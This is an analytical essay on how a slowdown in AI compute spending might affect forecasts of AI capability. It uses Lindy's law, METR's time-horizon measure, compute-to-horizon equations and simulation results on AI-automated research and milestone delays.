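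The average of several scenarios can also mislead. If continued growth has a 20 percent chance and the other three paths split the rest equally, the average for year 5 is 120 units. That is more than twice what developers buy on any path with a ceiling of 10, and less than a third of what they buy if growth continues. A company that planned for the average would be badly prepared in every case.

Averaging different forecasters' predictions works better. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, note that combined forecasts perform well, particularly when their methods differ enough that their errors are not closely related. The median forecast in the 2022 tournament was considerably more accurate than the typical participant's, though no better than extending the trend. Capex analysts all start from the same company guidance, so their errors tend to be in the same direction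 and don't cancel out.

**Lindy's law** needs the least information. It says that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. For a trend of age t, the chance that it ends within the next x years is:

x / (t + x)

The formula assumes that today is a random moment in the life of the trend. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A trend that is t years old ends within x years if that share is above t / (t + x), and the probability of this is x / (t + x). *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* dates the start of the AI scaling era to 2019, seven years ago. The chance that the era ends within two years is therefore 2/9, or 22 percent.

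Seven more years is the median remaining life, though the post calls it the average. The mean is infinite because the formula leaves a substantial chance of extremely long lives. A 90 percent interval runs from about four months to 133 years, so Lindy's law is of little use for predicting a date.

The result also depends on when the trend began, and AI spending has several plausible starting dates.

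| Trend | Approximate age in years | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of ending within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler capex since GPT-4 | 3.5 | 36% | 59% |
| AI scaling since 2019 | 7 | 22% | 42% |
| Training costs since 2016 | 10 | 17% | 33% |
| Training compute since 2010 | 16 | 11% | 24% |

Training compute cannot keep growing at its full rate for long after spending stops, so the first and last rows can't both be right about the same slowdown. A forecaster can get a probability of 11 or 36 percent, depending on which trend they measure.

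Sandberg and colleagues warn against using the same reasoning to estimate the ceiling. It would again give twice the current level, which would put today's spending halfway up the curve. But growth that follows an S-curve is near the bottom or the top most of the time, so halfway is the least likely place to be. They cautiously accept the reasoning for estimating the date of the turning point if the starting date is known.

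Lindy's law also assumes that the forecaster knows nothing else, which is untrue here. If AI investment grew 1.7x a year from the 1.8 percent of US GDP that Goldman Sachs estimates for 2026, it would equal GDP in a little over eight years, even with the economy growing 5 percent a year. Under Lindy's law, the capex trend has a 30 percent chance of lasting longer than that.

Over one or two years, such limits matter much less, and the law is a useful check on anyone who claims that growth is about to end without saying why. But it estimates only when the trend will change. A gradual bend, a sudden stop and a crash all count as the end of the trend, so the law can't be used to divide the 22 percent among them.

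## What the shape means for forecasts of AI capability

To forecast AI capabilities from a spending path, forecasters need a measure that rises steadily with compute. Many use the time horizon, introduced in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how a model's time horizon is calculated. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's success rate against the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success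 rate. Both horizons are measured in human time, and the model itself usually takes several times less.

### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues connect the time horizon to compute with two equations. In the first, the horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

Efficiency doubles when developers learn to get the same result from half the compute. Epoch AI quotes Amodei as saying that frontier companies regularly find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and very occasionally 10x.

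The second equation describes how fast they find them:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ measures the effect of additional experiments, and β reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E grows at a constant exponential rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate.

If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a developer's research compute, the two equations combine into one:

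horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ/β) × research compute growth

Growth is again measured in logarithms, and γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises 1 percent and algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If it is, halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the horizon.

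The paper estimates γ at 0.45 and uses a λ/β of 0.95 for OpenAI. At these values, ten times as much training compute would make the horizon 2.8 times as long if the algorithms stayed the same, and 7.7 times as long if ten times as many experiments also improved the algorithms.

In the worked example, a kink cuts compute growth from 3.36x to 1.4x a year, which is 28 percent of the former rate on a log scale. A horizon that had been doubling every 7 months would then double every 25 months.

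### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models that use the same algorithms but differ in compute should lie on a straight line when horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's from benchmark scores.

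A single slope for all 30 data points explained about 91 percent of the variation within the groups (R² = 0.906). The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, so some sizes use their compute less efficiently than others. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the minimum needed to reach the same training loss, and R² rose to 0.949.

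The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude, but it tests only the first equation. It provides no evidence that algorithms improve in proportion to experimental compute, a relationship that accounts for about half of the horizon's growth in the worked example.

Some flattening remained even after the adjustment. A curve with diminishing returns fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and implies much longer delays from a slowdown. Under OpenAI's spending projection, the ability to do tasks that take a human a week would arrive seven years late instead of two.

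*Slowdown After 2028* gives one reason to expect diminishing returns from more compute, which is a shortage of training text. It estimates that a very sparse model (one that uses only a small part of its network at a time) trained on the projected 2028 system would ideally need 1,400 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, held only about 240 trillion unfiltered tokens before 2023. Developers can repeat text or train on video, but more compute may then improve models less than it used to.

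### Why later milestones slip further

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, under which compute growth slows after about 2028. In their projection, AI reaches 50 percent reliability on tasks that take a human a month in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

Each doubling of the horizon takes longer after a slowdown, so milestones that are more doublings away are delayed more. With the kink above, each remaining doubling adds 18 months to the delay. The 80 percent horizon is shorter than the 50 percent one, so it needs more doublings to reach the same length. If it were a quarter as long when growth slowed, it would need two more doublings, which would add three years to the delay.

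The next table applies this to the three paths in the worked example. It assumes that the horizon grows by the same factor as the compute bought each year, since Whitfill and colleagues find that OpenAI's horizon and research compute have grown at nearly the same rate. It also assumes that spending on the correction path levels off at 10 after it recovers.

| Horizon, as a multiple of its starting length | Years needed if growth never slows | Delay with an S-curve, years | Delay with a kink, years | Delay with a correction, years |
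|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The shape of the slowdown matters most for milestones that fall near it. An S-curve delays even the early ones, but a kink doesn't. A correction has its largest effect just after the peak, when the horizon stays nearly flat for two years. The horizon doesn't shrink, because a developer that loses funding keeps the models it has already trained. For distant milestones, the delay is the same on all three paths and depends only on the ceiling and on chip prices.

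These differences probably overstate the effect for a developer that owns its chips, because its research compute depends on all its working chips, not only those it bought that year.

Whitfill and colleagues also tested what happens if algorithmic progress depends on researchers as well as compute. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The forecast is therefore not very sensitive to human labor, although it could be more sensitive to AI labor.

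### Horizons now double twice as fast

The seven-month doubling time is out of date. METR (2026) re-estimated its trend in January with more long tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at a seven-month doubling time. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks.

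If a work-month is 160 hours, a 27-hour horizon must double 2.6 more times to reach one. At the current pace, that would happen around the end of summer 2027. Whitfill and colleagues' original trend put this milestone in 2029, and their slowdown delayed it to 2033. On the faster trend, models reach it before the slowdown starts, so the slowdown doesn't delay it. By the start of 2028, models would be able to do tasks of about two months, and if the kink didn't come until the end of that year, they would have reached tasks of nearly two years.

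The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But a plausible systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR's January task set had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

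Compute growth can't explain the faster pace. With the worked example's numbers, the model produces a 3.6-month doubling time only if research compute grows more than tenfold a year, and even the compute used in frontier training runs has grown only about fivefold a year. Something else has changed, and a forecast of what happens when spending stops depends on what that is.

| Reason for the faster doubling | Doubling time after spending stops growing |
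|---|---|
| Compute growth now lengthens horizons twice as fast | 13 months |
| A temporary boost, which ends | 25 months |
| A new source of progress that doesn't need more compute | 5.7 months |

In the first row, horizon growth stays proportional to compute growth. The second row uses the same proportional link but starts from the old trend. In the third, only the original part of the growth slows, so horizons lengthen faster after the stop than they did before 2025.

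*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, gave capability growth a temporary boost. Developers had begun to put much more compute into it, but they can raise its share of the budget quickly only while that share is small. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate was still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

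Horizons on everyday work are much shorter than METR-based estimates. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares those estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80 percent reliability, the METR-based horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR also cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most real work.

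That gap makes the spending path more important. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 18 months at the current pace. If those doublings came after an abrupt slowdown and took 13 to 25 months each, real work would trail the benchmark by 5.5 to 10.5 years.

### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits algorithmic progress, so their model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without more hardware. There is now some evidence of the feedback that could start one.

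*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's October 2026 study of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3x to 3x. It thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it.

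The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the study, is more confident. Her *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed a threshold in its safety policy, which is progress twice as fast as before and plausibly due to AI instead of more compute.

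Even if AI caused the acceleration, it happened while Anthropic's compute spending was growing about 4x a year. Automated researchers need compute both to run and to test their ideas, so it is unclear whether they would be as useful with a flat supply of chips.

The AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI may automate its own development, gives compute a large role. Its builders estimate that ten times as much experimental compute multiplies research effort by about 2.5, while a hundred times as much coding labor only doubles it. With one forecaster's settings, AI takes over all coding at an AI company in 2030 and becomes superintelligent 1.3 years later. The same settings show how much the date of a kink matters:

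| When compute stops growing | AI takes over coding | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

A two-year difference in the date of the kink moves the first milestone by about eight years. The simulation stops compute growth completely, whereas a flat budget would still buy more compute each year, so the real delays should be shorter. The AI Futures Project's newer forecasts also put comparable milestones much earlier, which leaves less time for a spending slowdown to happen first.

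Most forecasts of AI capability don't consider a slowdown. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes a model variant in which compute grows about 2.8x a year whatever happens, and considers this reasonable over two years "absent a market crash". In that variant, AI surpasses top human experts in February 2029 if it is slow to learn which research results will hold up in practice, and in June 2027 if it learns this quickly. Over such a short period, the assumed speed of learning can matter more than the exact shape of the spending path.

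A slowdown could also be worse because some algorithmic improvements help little in small models and a lot in large ones. If training runs stop growing, developers lose the extra benefit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one technique saves 10 percent at a small scale but makes training four times as efficient with 100,000 times the compute. Davidson thinks the effect on self-accelerating research is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time.

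### The lag between compute and progress

AI progress would slow later than compute growth. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 to become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to make much larger training runs work, and they can keep finding better algorithms with the experimental compute they already have. The commenter guesses, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff today, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

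Whitfill and colleagues' second equation allows a check on this guess. If experimental compute stops growing, the rate of algorithmic progress halves after:

1 / (λ × previous growth of experimental compute)

If ten times as much compute gives 2.5 times the research effort, λ is 0.4. With previous growth of 3.36x a year (a natural log of 1.21), the formula gives 2.1 years, which is consistent with the guess.

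Whitfill and colleagues leave out this delay, because they think that algorithmic progress adjusts within months. With a λ of 0.4, it would take much longer. If compute growth falls to 1.4x a year, algorithmic progress takes 3.6 years to halve. The slowdown in horizons then comes in two parts:

| Time since the kink | Horizon growth, as a share of its old rate | Doubling time, if it was 7 months before |
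|---|---|---|
| Just after | 63% | 11 months |
| 3.6 years | 39% | 18 months |
| Eventually | 28% | 25 months |

Even an abrupt stop in spending produces a fairly gradual slowdown in capability growth, because capability lags spending. A two-year financing correction could be over before its full effect on algorithms appears. Rapid progress in 2029 would therefore be weak evidence that the spending boom was still going on.

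### A tenth of the compute

A 2026 analysis based on the AI Futures Model considered a much larger shock, in which a company's compute is cut to a tenth and stays there. That company took about six times as long to reach the next milestones as an equally capable company that kept its compute and staff fixed, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

Many forecasting models estimate capability by multiplying all the compute a developer has used for training by the efficiency of its current algorithms. This works badly for a sudden cut in training spending. Dividing the total by ten to represent a tenfold cut implies that the developer loses capabilities it still has. Leaving the total unchanged implies that every new algorithm improves old training runs without any more compute, so the cut hardly matters.

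The analysis instead treats AI development as one continuous training run:

yearly gain in effective compute = training compute per year × software efficiency

Effective compute is the running total and represents the company's capability. A better algorithm only helps with training done after its discovery. The cut immediately reduces the yearly gain to a tenth. Growth then partly recovers as software improves, but software improves more slowly because the company can run fewer experiments.

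At any given level of capability, the company with less compute must have better software to make up for its smaller training runs. It has already found more of the easy improvements, so the next ones are harder. In the notation of Whitfill and colleagues, the slowdown works out to:

slowdown = 10^((λ + β) / (1 + β))

If ideas got no harder to find, β would be 0 and the slowdown would be 10^λ, or 2.5x if λ is 0.4. If they got harder to find very quickly, the slowdown would approach the full 10x. A λ of 0.4 and Whitfill and colleagues' λ/β of 0.95 give 3.8x, near the low end of the interval. The sixfold median requires ideas to get harder to find considerably faster than those values imply.

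The analysis ran the simulation with many combinations of plausible parameters. The largest source of uncertainty was the current speed of software progress. A cut two years before AI takes over coding gave a slowdown closer to 5x. This result may be too low if some advances require training a new model from scratch, because a company with a tenth of the compute would need far longer to match its old model.

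None of the three spending paths comes close to a cut this large. Even in the correction, where spending halves, the stock of working chips keeps growing. The analysis is more relevant to a single developer that loses access to rented chips, for example if suppliers end their contracts. The same relationship implies that a developer that lost half its compute would slow down by about 1.7x, compared with keeping its compute fixed.
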